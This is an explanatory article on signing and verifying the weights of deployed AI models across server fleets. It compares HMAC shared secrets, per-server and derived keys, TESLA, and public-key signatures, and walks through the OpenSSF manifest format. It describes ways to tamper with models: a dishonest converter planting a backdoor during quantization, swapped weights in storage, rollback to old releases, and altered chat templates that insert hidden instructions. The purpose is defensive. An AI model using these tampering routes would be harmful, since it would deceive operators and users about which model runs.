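# Signatures, key rotation and transparency logs for fleets of deployed AI models, compared with shared-secret schemes

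## What a fleet must check before it loads a model

A large language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and software combines them with each input to compute an output. The weights are in ordinary files, so anyone who can write to the files can change how the model behaves. An operator with many users copies the files to many machines. Its fleet is all the servers and devices that run its models. Model signing attaches cryptographic evidence to the files so that each machine can check, before loading them, whether they are the ones the operator approved.

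Software publishers have signed their programs for decades, and much of what they learned also applies to model weights. But weights are huge, pass through several hands and formats, and can't be read the way code can. A reviewer who might spot a strange line in a program couldn't look through billions of weights and see that someone had changed a few thousand of them.

A hypothetical operator runs one model of 70 billion weights on 5,000 servers. At two bytes per weight the model takes up 140 GB, the size that *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) also uses for a model of this class. The operator splits the weights into 30 files of a little under 5 GB each and publishes one release a week, so the fleet must transfer 700 TB and check 150,000 files every week. After a year, the operator has also approved 51 releases that are now superseded, and a server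 that checks only for approval will accept any of them.

### From training to a server's memory

If someone tampers with the training data, the code or the first saved copy of the weights before the weights are signed, the operator will sign the altered weights in good faith and later signature checks will pass. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists a related open gap. A model's integrity depends on its training data, but current methods have no efficient way to link the two cryptographically. The OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation), which maintains a widely used signing format for models, gives the handover after training as a main reason for signing, since the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into production.

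Somebody often converts the weights between signing and loading, commonly by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 where training used 16, so that the model needs less memory. The converted file shares almost no bytes with the original, so a signature on the original does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a new signature by the converter shows who made the converted file, but not whether the conversion was honest. A dishonest converter can plant a backdoor and still sign the result validly.

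A recipient also can't always verify a converted model by redoing the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai quantized one model from identical source files on an Apple machine and a Linux machine, using the same release of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The outputs differed between the machines in three of the four formats, although nobody had tampered with anything. Changing one compiler setting made the outputs match in all four, but a recipient would have to know about that setting.

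The finished release goes into storage, usually a cloud bucket or a public model hub, and each server fetches it from there. Kliukovkin describes the usual set-up in KServe, a common system for serving models on clusters of machines. Each time a new copy of the model starts, a helper program downloads the weights from a configured address and passes them on without checking them. An attacker who has taken over the bucket can overwrite the files. Someone with access to the hub account can re-point a name so that the same address leads to different weights, and someone on the network path can alter the download. In each case the server starts normally and serves the wrong model. The cluster software has rules about what may start, but it applies them before the download and doesn't inspect the downloaded files.

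Encrypting the connection protects a model only in transit. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, gives no protection against changes made after the encrypted connection ends. TLS also doesn't detect whether a file was swapped before it was sent from a storage bucket that an attacker controls.

The last step is loading the model from the server's disk into memory, and an early check can miss changes made before then. In Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe, the helper program verifies the files once, at start-up, and leaves them on a volume shared with other programs in the same unit. A malicious program there could alter the files after the check. If the model server alone crashes and restarts, it reads the files again without a second check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*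 criticises current checks for covering the model file but not the libraries and hardware drivers around it, although tampering with any of these can also affect the model.

### Digests, tags and signatures

Every method of checking files starts from a hash function. A hash function *H* takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a standard choice, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or 140 GB. There are more possible inputs than digests, so different inputs with the same digest must exist. What matters is whether anyone can find them, and cryptographers ask for two properties:

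- Second-preimage resistance: given an input *x*, nobody can feasibly find a different *x′* with *H(x′) = H(x)*.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs *x* and *x′* with *H(x) = H(x′)*.

The difference is who chooses *x*. An outsider who wants to replace a release that the operator made honestly has to find a file that matches an existing digest, which takes around 2^256 attempts for an ideal 256-bit hash function. An employee who helps prepare the release can vary two files, one harmless and one harmful, until their digests match. This takes only around 2^128 attempts, which is still far too many to be feasible. With a weak hash function, however, the employee could submit the harmless file for approval and ship the other.

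A digest by itself just moves the problem, since the server must get the correct digest from somewhere. If it lies in the bucket next to the weights, whoever swaps the weights will swap the digest too. The operator could write it into each server's configuration, but then 5,000 configurations change every week, over a channel that needs protection of its own. Message authentication codes (MACs) and signatures let a server accept a digest that arrived by an untrusted route. Each consists of three operations, with *m* for the message, which in practice is a short list of file digests:

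| Operation | MAC | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Make a key | Choose one random secret *k* | Generate a private key *sk* and a matching public key *pk* |
| Tag or sign | Compute *t = Tag(k, m)* | Compute *s = Sign(sk, m)* |
| Check | Recompute *Tag(k, m)* and compare it with *t* | Run *Check(pk, m, s)*, which accepts or rejects |

The usual MAC is HMAC, which needs only a hash function: *HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m))*. The values *a* and *b* are fixed public constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and *k* is padded to the hash function's block length. Signatures use different mathematics, but the recipient follows a similar routine. *Sentry* (2025) describes the recipient repeating the hashing and then verifying the signature.

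Both kinds of scheme must be unforgeable. In the formal definition, an attacker can request valid tags or signatures on as many messages as it likes, choosing each message after seeing the earlier answers. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible probability of then producing a tag or signature that passes the check on a message it never requested. For signatures, the attacker also has the public key from the start, but for MACs it has no key, since *k* would let it compute any tag. The MAC guarantee therefore doesn't cover forgeries by holders of *k*, which include every machine that checks tags.

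The definition also counts only signatures on new messages as forgeries. An attacker can therefore present last March's release with its genuine signature, and the check will accept it.

### Four adversaries

How much any of this helps depends on whom the operator is up against. Four cases cover most of the ground.

1. The storage attacker controls the bucket, the hub account or the network, and can replace, withhold or replay any file there, but has none of the operator's keys. Such an attacker can simply delete the signature, so Kliukovkin argues that a server has to refuse to start when the signature is missing or the check itself breaks down. The price is that the attacker can then keep servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm.
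2. The server attacker has full control of one machine and reads every secret on it. No check on that machine means anything any more, because the attacker can skip it. What remains to protect is the other 4,999.
3. The release insider has the right to approve releases, or can get someone to approve them, and uses it to sign bad weights. Every server will accept the result. The operator can require several people to approve, or publish each release in a transparency log, a record that nobody can quietly rewrite, so that others at least have a chance to notice.
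4. The misreporting operator controls the whole fleet and all its keys, and later tells a customer, an auditor or a court that it ran different weights from the ones it did run. Here the injured party stands outside the fleet, and nothing that the servers check for themselves will help.

Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that in October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours through third-party business software. Anthropic said the agents never reached source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The episode is evidence that an outsider can get into a leading developer's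 network, but not that anyone has tampered with weights there.

### What a check can establish

Verifying a model involves at least four separate properties, though people often treat them as one. Integrity means the bytes are the ones somebody approved. Origin means knowing who approved them. Freshness means the release is the current one. Later proof means having evidence that will convince an outsider, perhaps years afterwards, of what the operator released or ran.

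A digest from a trustworthy source establishes only integrity. A signature also establishes origin, as does a MAC, though more weakly because any holder of the key could have produced the tag. Freshness requires a further check, because none of these prevents rollback, in which an attacker makes a machine accept an old release that the operator validly signed but has since replaced. If the example operator fixes a dangerous flaw in week 30, a storage attacker can bring it back by serving the files from week 29, without breaking any cryptography. Kliukovkin adds a variant in which the attacker substitutes a different model signed by the same party. The KServe proposal therefore compares the model's name, and its version if it has one, with what the server expects. It does not specify how a server should learn that a newer version exists.

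Later proof is the hardest of the four. A signature shows that the operator approved certain weights, but the operator can load different ones without outsiders being able to tell. The law is beginning to give officials and auditors reason to ask for this proof. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers of frontier models to report to the state, within 72 hours of learning of it, any unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. From January 1, 2028, developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

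The act does not require signatures, logs or any other specific technique. Its duty to guard weights applies only to frontier models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and ends once a model is released. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, a model of 70 billion weights would exceed that threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens, so the example fleet's model would probably not be covered. Still, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that Illinois, California and New York have together set a de facto national standard for the largest developers.

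A fleet with all four properties may still be running a dangerous model. Google (2023) promoted model signing but conceded that signing cannot resolve every question a user has about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise says that a basic signature establishes only authenticity and integrity, and that more elaborate records are needed to cover a model's ancestry and its compliance with policy. The signature on a model's weights remains valid even if the model learned to write malware from its training data.

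Signing also does not keep the weights secret. A thief who copies all 30 files gets a working model with its signature intact. Secrecy requires encryption and control over who can read the files.

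## Shared secret or public-key signature

The example operator publishes a manifest with each week's weights. The manifest is about three kilobytes of text and lists the paths and digests of the model's 30 files. Once a server has authenticated the manifest, it can check all 140 GB of weights by hashing the files and comparing the results with the listed digests. The choice between a MAC and a signature therefore determines how the 5,000 servers authenticate the manifest.

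HMAC is the obvious candidate, and cryptographers have studied it since the 1990s. It has a weakness in a fleet, but this is unrelated to the quality of the cryptography.

### Checking a release with HMAC

Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, which engineers usually call RFC 2104, gave the construction in the form still in use. With SHA-256, which reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes, the HMAC formula becomes:

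*HMAC(k, m) = H((k₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))*

Here *k₀* is the key padded with zeros, *ipad* is the hexadecimal byte 36 repeated 64 times, and *opad* is the hexadecimal byte 5C repeated 64 times.

With a simpler tag, *H(k ‖ m)*, someone without the key who had seen the tag on one manifest could compute the tag on a longer manifest that begins with the same text. That might be enough to add a file to an approved release. HMAC's second, outer hash prevents this, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) explain in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025) set out a plan for the draft to replace the older federal standard.

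Before the first release, the operator picks *k* at random and delivers it secretly to every server. Each week it computes a tag *t* on the new manifest and publishes both. A server then does the following:

1. It downloads *m* and *t*.
2. It XORs the padded key with *ipad*, puts the result in front of *m* and hashes everything, which gives a 32-byte inner digest.
3. It XORs the padded key with *opad*, puts the result in front of the inner digest and hashes again. The output, *t′*, is the tag that *m* ought to have.
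4. It compares *t′* with *t* and refuses to load the model if they differ.
5. It hashes the 30 files and compares each digest with the one in the manifest.

An HMAC tag is very hard to forge without the key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery at 128 bits, meaning a forger would need about 2^128 computations. They require a key of at least 16 bytes. Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage keys shorter than the hash output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256, and the example operator loses nothing by following that advice.

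But by the end of step 3, the server has computed the correct tag for *m*, whatever *m* is. Someone with the server's key can therefore run steps 2 and 3 on a manifest of malicious files and write *t′* down instead of comparing it. The result is a forgery that the other 4,999 servers will accept. No patch can fix this, because a server checks a tag by computing it. According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, a correct tag establishes only that it came from "someone that knows the secret key", and in this fleet 5,000 machines hold that key.

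### Checking a release with a signature

With a signature, the operator generates a key pair, keeps the private key on one well-guarded machine and gives every server the public key. The operator hashes the manifest and signs the digest. Each server downloads the manifest and the signature, hashes the manifest and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. It then hashes the 30 files as before. Steps 1 and 5 hardly change, but a calculation that can confirm a signature and cannot make one replaces steps 2 to 4.

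RSA is the oldest and easiest to follow of the algorithms that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves. The public key is a pair of numbers (*n*, *e*), and the private key contains another number *d*. To sign a padded digest *x*, the operator computes *s = x^d mod n*, the remainder when *n* divides *x^d*. The server computes *s^e mod n* and should get *x* back. With toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the operator turns 4 into 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the server turns 16 back into 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Anyone who can split *n* into its prime factors can easily find *d* from the public key. Factoring 33 takes a moment, but no ordinary computer can factor the values of *n* used in practice, which are at least 2,048 bits long.

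NIST notes that a public key needs no secrecy, "but its integrity must be maintained". An attacker who overwrites the public key on a server can make that server accept anything, but the damage is limited to that server, which the attacker already controlled.

### What a leak costs

Suppose each of the 5,000 servers has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its keys, through a bug, a careless backup or a break-in, and that the servers leak independently of one another. The chance that none of them leaks in a year is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. So the chance that a fleet-wide secret gets out is:

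*1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%*

On average, five of the 5,000 servers would leak the shared secret each year, and the first leak would come after about ten weeks. With only ten servers, the chance of a leak in any given year would be 1%.

An attacker who finds the shared secret still needs a way to put files where the servers fetch them. The storage attacker already has that access, so the secret was the only remaining protection. With signatures, the same five leaks would reveal only a public key, which the operator could safely publish.

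The 0.1% is invented, and real servers' leaks tend to happen together rather than independently, because the servers run the same disk image, share administrators and have the same bugs. This makes the chance of at least one leak lower than 99.3%. If half of each server's risk came from a flaw common to the whole fleet, the chance would be about 92%, and if nine tenths did, about 39%. If all the servers leaked together or not at all, it would be 0.1%.

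Other leaks push the figure up, because a secret that everybody needs tends to end up in places other than servers. Web servers that run ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, use a MAC to protect data that they send to a browser and later receive back. Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) warns that anyone with the MAC key can forge this data. Microsoft found more than 3,000 such keys in public code repositories and other online sources, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Warns of ViewState Code Injection Attacks Using Publicly Disclosed Machine Keys* (2025), and in late 2024 an attacker used one to plant a tool for running commands on a server. A site whose developers had copied one of those keys was exposed from its first day, however well they ran their own machines.

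The Python library for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running AI models, had a similar fault in 2026. It used HMAC to protect the functions it sent to training jobs, but kept the key in environment variables, which appeared in each job's description. According to OSV's *SageMaker Python SDK has Exposed HMAC* (2026), an attacker with permission to view job descriptions could extract the key and forge functions in the storage bucket. The matching GCVE entry (2026) confirms that the job would then run them. With a public-key signature, the job description would have exposed only the public key. Amazon fixed the fault in version 2.256.0.

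Cleaning up after a leak is also harder with a shared secret. Attackers used flaws catalogued in 2025 to steal keys from servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, and the stolen keys still worked after the security update was installed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* told administrators to patch first and then replace the key on every server in the group. CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks* reported that Microsoft also called replacing the keys "critical". Microsoft's *Improved ASP.NET view state security and key management* describes a single job that changes the keys, but somebody has to notice the theft first, which is hard because the original key stays in place when it is copied.

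### A separate key for each server

A defender of MACs could give a good reply to these objections by proposing a separate key for each server. The operator would then compute 5,000 tags on each manifest instead of one. At 32 bytes per tag, that adds 160 kB to a 140 GB release. The added computation is also trivial, because tagging a 3 kB manifest means hashing roughly 50 blocks. All 5,000 tags therefore need about 250,000 blocks, compared with more than two billion for hashing the model once.

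This fully fixes the leak from a single server, because an attacker who reads that server's key can forge releases only for that server, which the attacker already controls. The 99.3% is therefore not enough reason on its own to reject MACs for fleets.

The remaining weakness is the store where the operator keeps the 5,000 keys. Anyone who can read it can forge tags for every server. A private signing key is also a single point of failure, so this weakness alone doesn't favor signatures. But the operator needs the signing key only once a week, to sign the release, and can keep it offline the rest of the time. The key store has to be within reach whenever a server joins, which happens constantly in a fleet that adds and removes servers with demand, because the week's release has no tag for a server that didn't exist when the release was tagged.

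Enrolling new servers is also harder with shared secrets. Because all its servers start from the same disk image, the operator can put a public key in the image but not a per-server secret. It has to send each new server its secret over a confidential channel, after checking that the server is its own. Servers often prove this with a certificate, and in those cases the shared-secret scheme still depends on a public-key system.

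Correlated leaks are also a bigger problem for per-server keys than for signatures. A flaw like the one in SageMaker, which exposes secrets without giving an attacker control of the machine, would let the attacker collect thousands of separate keys as easily as one.

### Keys derived by date and purpose

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has used MACs at enormous scale for years. Its customers tag their requests with a method called Signature Version 4, which despite its name is HMAC. A customer doesn't use the long-term secret directly. As AWS (2025) sets out, the customer's software derives a narrower key in four steps, each using the last result as its key:

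- *DateKey = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)*
- *RegionKey = HMAC(DateKey, region)*
- *ServiceKey = HMAC(RegionKey, service)*
- *SigningKey = HMAC(ServiceKey, "aws4_request")*

HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so a thief who gets Tuesday's key for one service in one region can't use it to derive the secret or Wednesday's key.

The example operator could do the same by keeping a master secret in a central service, deriving a key for each week as *HMAC(master, week)*, and sending the servers only the current key. A leaked key would then work for at most a week. Leaks would not become less frequent, though. Under the earlier assumptions, there is about a 9% chance in any given week that some server leaks that week's key. Until the key expires, the thief can forge for the whole fleet.

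Adding the server's name to the derivation fixes that. The central service also no longer needs to store 5,000 keys, because it can recompute each one from a 32-byte master secret. Dated keys help against rollback, since a server holding the week-30 key will reject a tag made with the week-29 key. However, anyone who obtains the master secret can still forge tags for every server and every week. The servers also have to fetch new keys every week over a channel that the operator must protect by other means.

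When several regions have to check the same request, AWS uses an extension called SigV4a instead of relying on the shared secret. The customer derives a key pair from the secret, and AWS checks requests with the public key. AWS's stated reason, which also applies to the fleet operator, is that it then needs to store only public keys, which can't be used to sign anything.

### Keeping the key away from the servers

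The operator could also have a central service check releases, so that servers don't check tags themselves. Each server hashes its files and sends the digests to the service, which approves or rejects them. No server holds a key that could tag a release, so a leak from one can't expose such a key.

But then the server must verify that the reply came from the service, because an attacker on the network could otherwise change "no" to "yes". It can do this through an encrypted web connection, which itself relies on signatures, or with a MAC under a per-server key, which brings back the key store. The service also no longer needs a MAC on the manifest, because it can keep a list of approved digests. The result is a trusted database that 5,000 servers must reach before they start. If the database is down, they either wait or load unchecked weights. An intruder who breaks into it can make every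 server accept any weights. Its one advantage over a bare signature is that the operator can withdraw a release by deleting its digest from the list.

Operators can also keep the fleet secret in a security chip, which many servers contain. The chip can use the key without revealing it, so a thief can't copy the key from the disk or from memory. But if the chip returns the HMAC of any message that software sends to it, an attacker who controls one server can have it tag a malicious manifest without seeing the key. To prevent this, the chip must accept a manifest and a tag, check the tag internally, and return only yes or no.

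With that restriction, the attacker can only guess, and guessing a full 256-bit tag is hopeless. Some systems shorten their tags to save space, which makes the number of guesses matter. Sönmez Turan and Brandão calculate that a system with 64-bit tags has to stop after 2^24 failed attempts, about 17 million, to keep the chance of forgery below 2^−40. A chip can enforce this limit on failed attempts.

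A well-designed chip therefore gives a MAC most of the protection a signature has against an attacker who breaks into a server. But all 5,000 chips hold the same secret, so an attacker who extracts it from one, perhaps after buying a retired server, has it for all of them. Extracting the secret is much harder than reading a file, and an operator might reasonably accept the risk for servers in guarded buildings. It would be unwise to accept it for a fleet of phones or cameras, which attackers can buy and take apart. Public-key signatures avoid this risk because the verification key on each device doesn't need to be secret.

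### Delayed disclosure

Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) observe in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (RFC 4082) that anyone who broadcasts to receivers that don't trust each other needs some asymmetry between sender and receiver. TESLA creates this asymmetry through timing rather than through the mathematics that signatures rely on. The sender tags a message using a key that nobody else has yet, and publishes the key later, when it is too late to use it for forging.

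The keys form a chain. The operator picks the last key, *K_N*, at random and works backwards with a one-way function *F*, so that *K_i = F(K_{i+1})*. Anyone who learns a key can compute all the earlier ones but none of the later ones. The operator gives each server the first key, *K_0*, in a way the server can authenticate, together with the timetable for disclosing the others.

Suppose the keys change every hour and the operator discloses each one two hours after its hour begins. At 9:10 the operator publishes a release whose manifest is tagged with a key derived from the 9 o'clock key. A server that receives the manifest at 9:20 checks whether the operator's clock could already have reached 11:00, allowing for the largest possible error in the server's own clock. If not, only the operator can have known the key when the manifest arrived, so the server keeps the manifest until the key arrives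 just after 11:00. The server then applies *F* to the key repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key that it already trusts, which proves that the new key belongs to the chain, and checks the tag in the usual way.

A two-hour wait matters little for a weekly release, since the server can download the weights in the meantime. The chain also needs little storage. A year of hourly keys is 8,760 links, but the methods that Perrig and colleagues cite let the operator store only about 13 values, roughly the base-2 logarithm of that number.

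A server that restarts or joins on Thursday has to reject the manifest's tag, because the key for Monday's 9 o'clock has been public for days and anybody could have made the tag. The operator would have to tag the current release again every hour for as long as any server might need to load it. TESLA suits live streams, where every receiver is listening at the time, but is a poor fit for files stored for later download.

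It also depends on clocks. A server whose clock is two hours slow will accept a forgery made with a disclosed key, so an attacker could get one accepted by tampering with the server's time source. Perrig and colleagues call the timing check "by far the most delicate point" in an implementation. Each server also has to authenticate *K_0*, typically by checking the operator's signature on it, and a fleet that can check that signature could check one on the manifest.

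### Settling a dispute

Suppose an auditor asks the operator which weights it approved in week 30, and the operator produces a manifest and a tag. The auditor needs the shared key to check the tag. Even a correct tag is almost no evidence of what the operator approved in week 30, because the operator could have written the manifest on the morning of the request and tagged it with the same key.

A tag is no better as evidence against the operator. If a former employee comes forward with a tagged manifest that lists dangerous weights, the operator can say that the employee made the tag, or that someone with access to any of the 5,000 servers did. The evidence fits these explanations as well as it fits the employee's. None of the repairs above changes this. Per-server keys reduce the number of parties who could have made the tag, but the operator and the server are always among them. With TESLA,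 anyone can make the tag once the key is disclosed. Sönmez Turan and Brandão say that a MAC's assurance is "not transferable to third parties".

Unlike a shared secret, a public key lets the auditor check a signature without being able to forge one. If only the operator has ever held the private key, only the operator could have signed. Standards writers call this property non-repudiation, because the signer can't later disown the signature.

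NIST has become more careful about claiming that a signature proves who signed. In its signature standard, NIST (2000) wrote that a recipient could use a signature "in proving to a third party" who had signed, since the signatory "cannot, at a later time, repudiate the signature". In the 2023 version, the signature serves "as evidence in demonstrating" who signed, and the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" it. The later wording is right because verifying a signature can show that somebody used the private key, but not who.

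A signer can most easily disown a signature by claiming that someone stole the key. Sometimes the claim will be true, and the date in a signed manifest can't settle the matter, because a thief can write any date into it before signing. An outsider also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the operator. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign something with it and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. It adds that if another party generates someone's key pair, that party must be trusted not to sign in the owner's name.

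Krawczyk and colleagues argue that breaking a MAC "would have no adversarial effect on information authenticated in the past". That is true for a server that checked a release last year and loaded it, but not for an auditor who checks the release today, because a forger could have made the tag this morning and passed it off as old. Signatures have the same problem. An operator that wants its evidence to last therefore needs an independent record of when each signature existed, and this is a large part of what a transparency log adds.

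### What each costs, and where a MAC belongs

People used to choose MACs for speed. Perrig and colleagues wrote in 2005 that symmetric cryptography was generally three to five orders of magnitude more efficient than public-key cryptography. That difference could be enough reason to choose a MAC for a sender who had to authenticate thousands of packets a second.

The difference in speed does not matter for a model. Hashing 140 GB with SHA-256 means processing about 2.2 billion blocks, and every server has to do that under either scheme. An HMAC over the manifest adds about 50 blocks. At the least favourable end of the 2005 range, a signature check takes 100,000 times as much computation as the HMAC, equivalent to about five million blocks, or less than a quarter of one percent of the hashing. Nobody would notice the difference at start-up, and the operator signs only once a week.

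A MAC is still the better tool for some jobs in the same fleet. If each server reports every minute which model it has loaded, the operator receives 7.2 million short reports a day, and only the operator needs to believe them. A MAC with a separate key for each server takes little computation and is sufficient here, since the operator gains nothing by forging a report to itself. Requests to AWS are similar. One customer sends the request, one service checks it, and in most cases AWS refuses it if it arrives more than five minutes after its time stamp. Perrig and colleagues write that a simple group key is enough when members can trust one another not to impersonate the sender. A laboratory with ten servers under one administrator may well meet that condition.

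HMAC is also much less vulnerable to quantum computers than the algorithms in NIST's 2023 signature standard, which NIST does not expect to withstand attacks from a large quantum computer. This is a reason to choose the signature algorithm carefully, but it does not justify using a shared secret, which would let thousands of machines approve a release.

The table shows how each scheme performs against each of the four adversaries. It assumes that the hardware chips return only yes or no, and that the derived keys change weekly but are the same on every server.

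| Scheme | Storage attacker | Server attacker | Release insider | Misreporting operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret for the fleet | Can't alter a release; can replay an old one | Can forge for all 5,000 servers | Succeeds, as does anyone who can read one server's key | Can make any tag at any time |
| A key per server | Can't alter; can replay | Can forge only for its own server | Succeeds, as does anyone who can read the key store | Can make any tag at any time |
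| Weekly derived key | Can't alter; can replay only within the week | Can forge for the fleet until the week ends | Succeeds, as does anyone who can read the master secret | Can make any tag at any time |
| Central checking service | Can't alter; can't replay a release that the service has withdrawn | Gets no key that helps against other servers | Succeeds, as does anyone who controls the service | Can rewrite its own list |
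| Fleet secret in hardware | Can't alter; can replay | Can forge for the fleet only after extracting the key from a chip | Succeeds | Can make any tag if it kept a copy of the secret |
| TESLA | Can't alter or replay while clocks are right | Gets only keys that other servers no longer accept | Succeeds | Can make any tag once the key is public |
| Signature | Can't alter; can replay | Gets only a public key | Succeeds | Can't easily disown what it signed, but can load something else |

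## Signing a model made of many files and checking it at load time

The example operator's manifest has to tie 30 large files and several small ones to one signature. If the operator signed each file separately, an attacker who controls the storage could combine file 7 from week 29 with the other 29 files from week 30. Every signature would be valid, and the server would load a model that nobody had trained or tested. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a single signed manifest for the whole collection, partly to prevent such mismatches.

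The operator builds the manifest in four steps:

1. List the path of every file, starting from the release's top folder.
2. Hash each file.
3. Sort the entries by path, using one fixed rule.
4. Write the sorted list in a fixed text format and sign it.

The sorting rule matters because computers list the same folder in different orders, and an auditor who rebuilds the list from the files needs to get the same text that was signed. A server already has the signed text, so it can check the signature whatever the order. People also use a hash of the whole list, called a root digest, as a short name for the model. The root digest has to cover the paths as well as the contents. Otherwise an attacker could rename a settings file so that the server no longer finds it, and the digest wouldn't change if the files still sorted in the same order. Auditors found that a digest in one of Meta's systems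 left out file names.

In step 2, the signer can choose how finely to divide the data. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests one hash for a small model, one per file for a larger model, and one per portion of a file for the very largest. SHA-256 processes its input in order, so hashing a single file uses only one processor core, while hashing 30 files can use 30 cores. Splitting the example model into 64 MB chunks would produce about 2,200 digests and add roughly 300 kB to the manifest. A server could then detect a bad chunk after reading 64 MB instead of a whole file of nearly 5 GB. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the OpenSSF's signing library can hash whole files or pieces of them, using SHA-256 or the faster BLAKE2.

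### The OpenSSF format, field by field

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts the manifest and its signature in a separate file next to the model. The model's files don't change, so the format works for any type of model. The signature file is a bundle containing an envelope, which in turn contains a statement.

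The statement is the manifest itself. It uses the format of in-toto, a framework for signed records about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives it four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists the items that the statement is about, each with a name and a digest.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim.
- `predicate` contains the claim's details.

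Descriptions of the signing tool differ on where the file list goes. The README of *model-signing 1.1.1* puts one pair of path and digest per file under `subject`. The *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* describes a check that reads a list called `resources` from the predicate and then compares one digest for the whole model. A shortened manifest for the example model in the second layout looks like this:

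```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9c41...e07b" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model signature, version 1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256" },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "chat_template.jinja",              "digest": "51d0...a6" },
      { "name": "config.json",                      "digest": "e83b...19" },
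      { "name": "load_model.py",                    "digest": "07fc...d2" },
      { "name": "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors", "digest": "b25e...4f" },
      ... 28 more weight files ...
      { "name": "model-00030-of-00030.safetensors", "digest": "3a97...c8" },
      { "name": "release.json",                     "digest": "f416...70" },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",                   "digest": "8d02...be" },
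      { "name": "tokenizer_config.json",            "digest": "62ca...35" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Real type fields contain long identifiers that look like web addresses, and real digests have 64 characters. With all 36 files, the statement is about five kilobytes. The example operator added `release.json`, which the freshness check will need.

The envelope follows a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows its three fields. `payload` holds the statement in Base64, which encodes any bytes as plain characters, so that programs that pass the envelope along can't break the signature by changing spaces or line breaks. `payloadType` identifies what the payload is. `signatures` holds one or more signatures, each with a `keyid` that identifies the signing key. The signature covers the type as well as the payload, so nobody can relabel a signed payload. It doesn't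 cover `keyid`, which is only a hint.

The bundle adds the data a server needs to check the signature. In StellaOps' *Sigstore Bundle Format* (2025), `mediaType` gives the format version, `dsseEnvelope` holds the envelope, and `verificationMaterial` holds certificates, log entries and time stamps. Because all of this is in one file, a server can check the signature offline, according to Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format*. A fleet of 5,000 servers can then start without depending on an outside service. But anyone can build a bundle around their own certificate, so each server still needs a key or certificate that it trusted before the download.

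The format leaves the operator three main ways to provide the keys:

- With a bare key, every server holds the operator's public key and nothing else. This is the simplest choice for an operator that both signs and runs the model.
- With certificates, each server holds a root certificate, and the bundle contains a chain of signed certificates leading from that root to the signing key. The operator can then change the signing key without touching the servers.
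- With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer logs in and gets a short-lived certificate for that identity. The server checks which identity signed and which login provider vouched for it.

According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing tool also works with hardware devices that keep the private key inside them. None of the options that Maruseac and colleagues list uses a shared secret. An operator could put an HMAC tag on the same manifest without changing the file list or the hashing, but the tag would have the weakness already described.

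### What the manifest has to cover

Weights determine only part of what a model does. A release usually includes several other kinds of file that can change its behavior:

- The tokenizer turns text into the numbers that the model takes as input. An altered tokenizer can replace one word with another before the text reaches the model.
- The chat template arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into one input. One added line can put a hidden instruction into every conversation.
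- Configuration files set the model's structure and the rules for ending an answer. Some also name code for the server to run.
- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model. A few hundred megabytes can change how all 140 GB behave.
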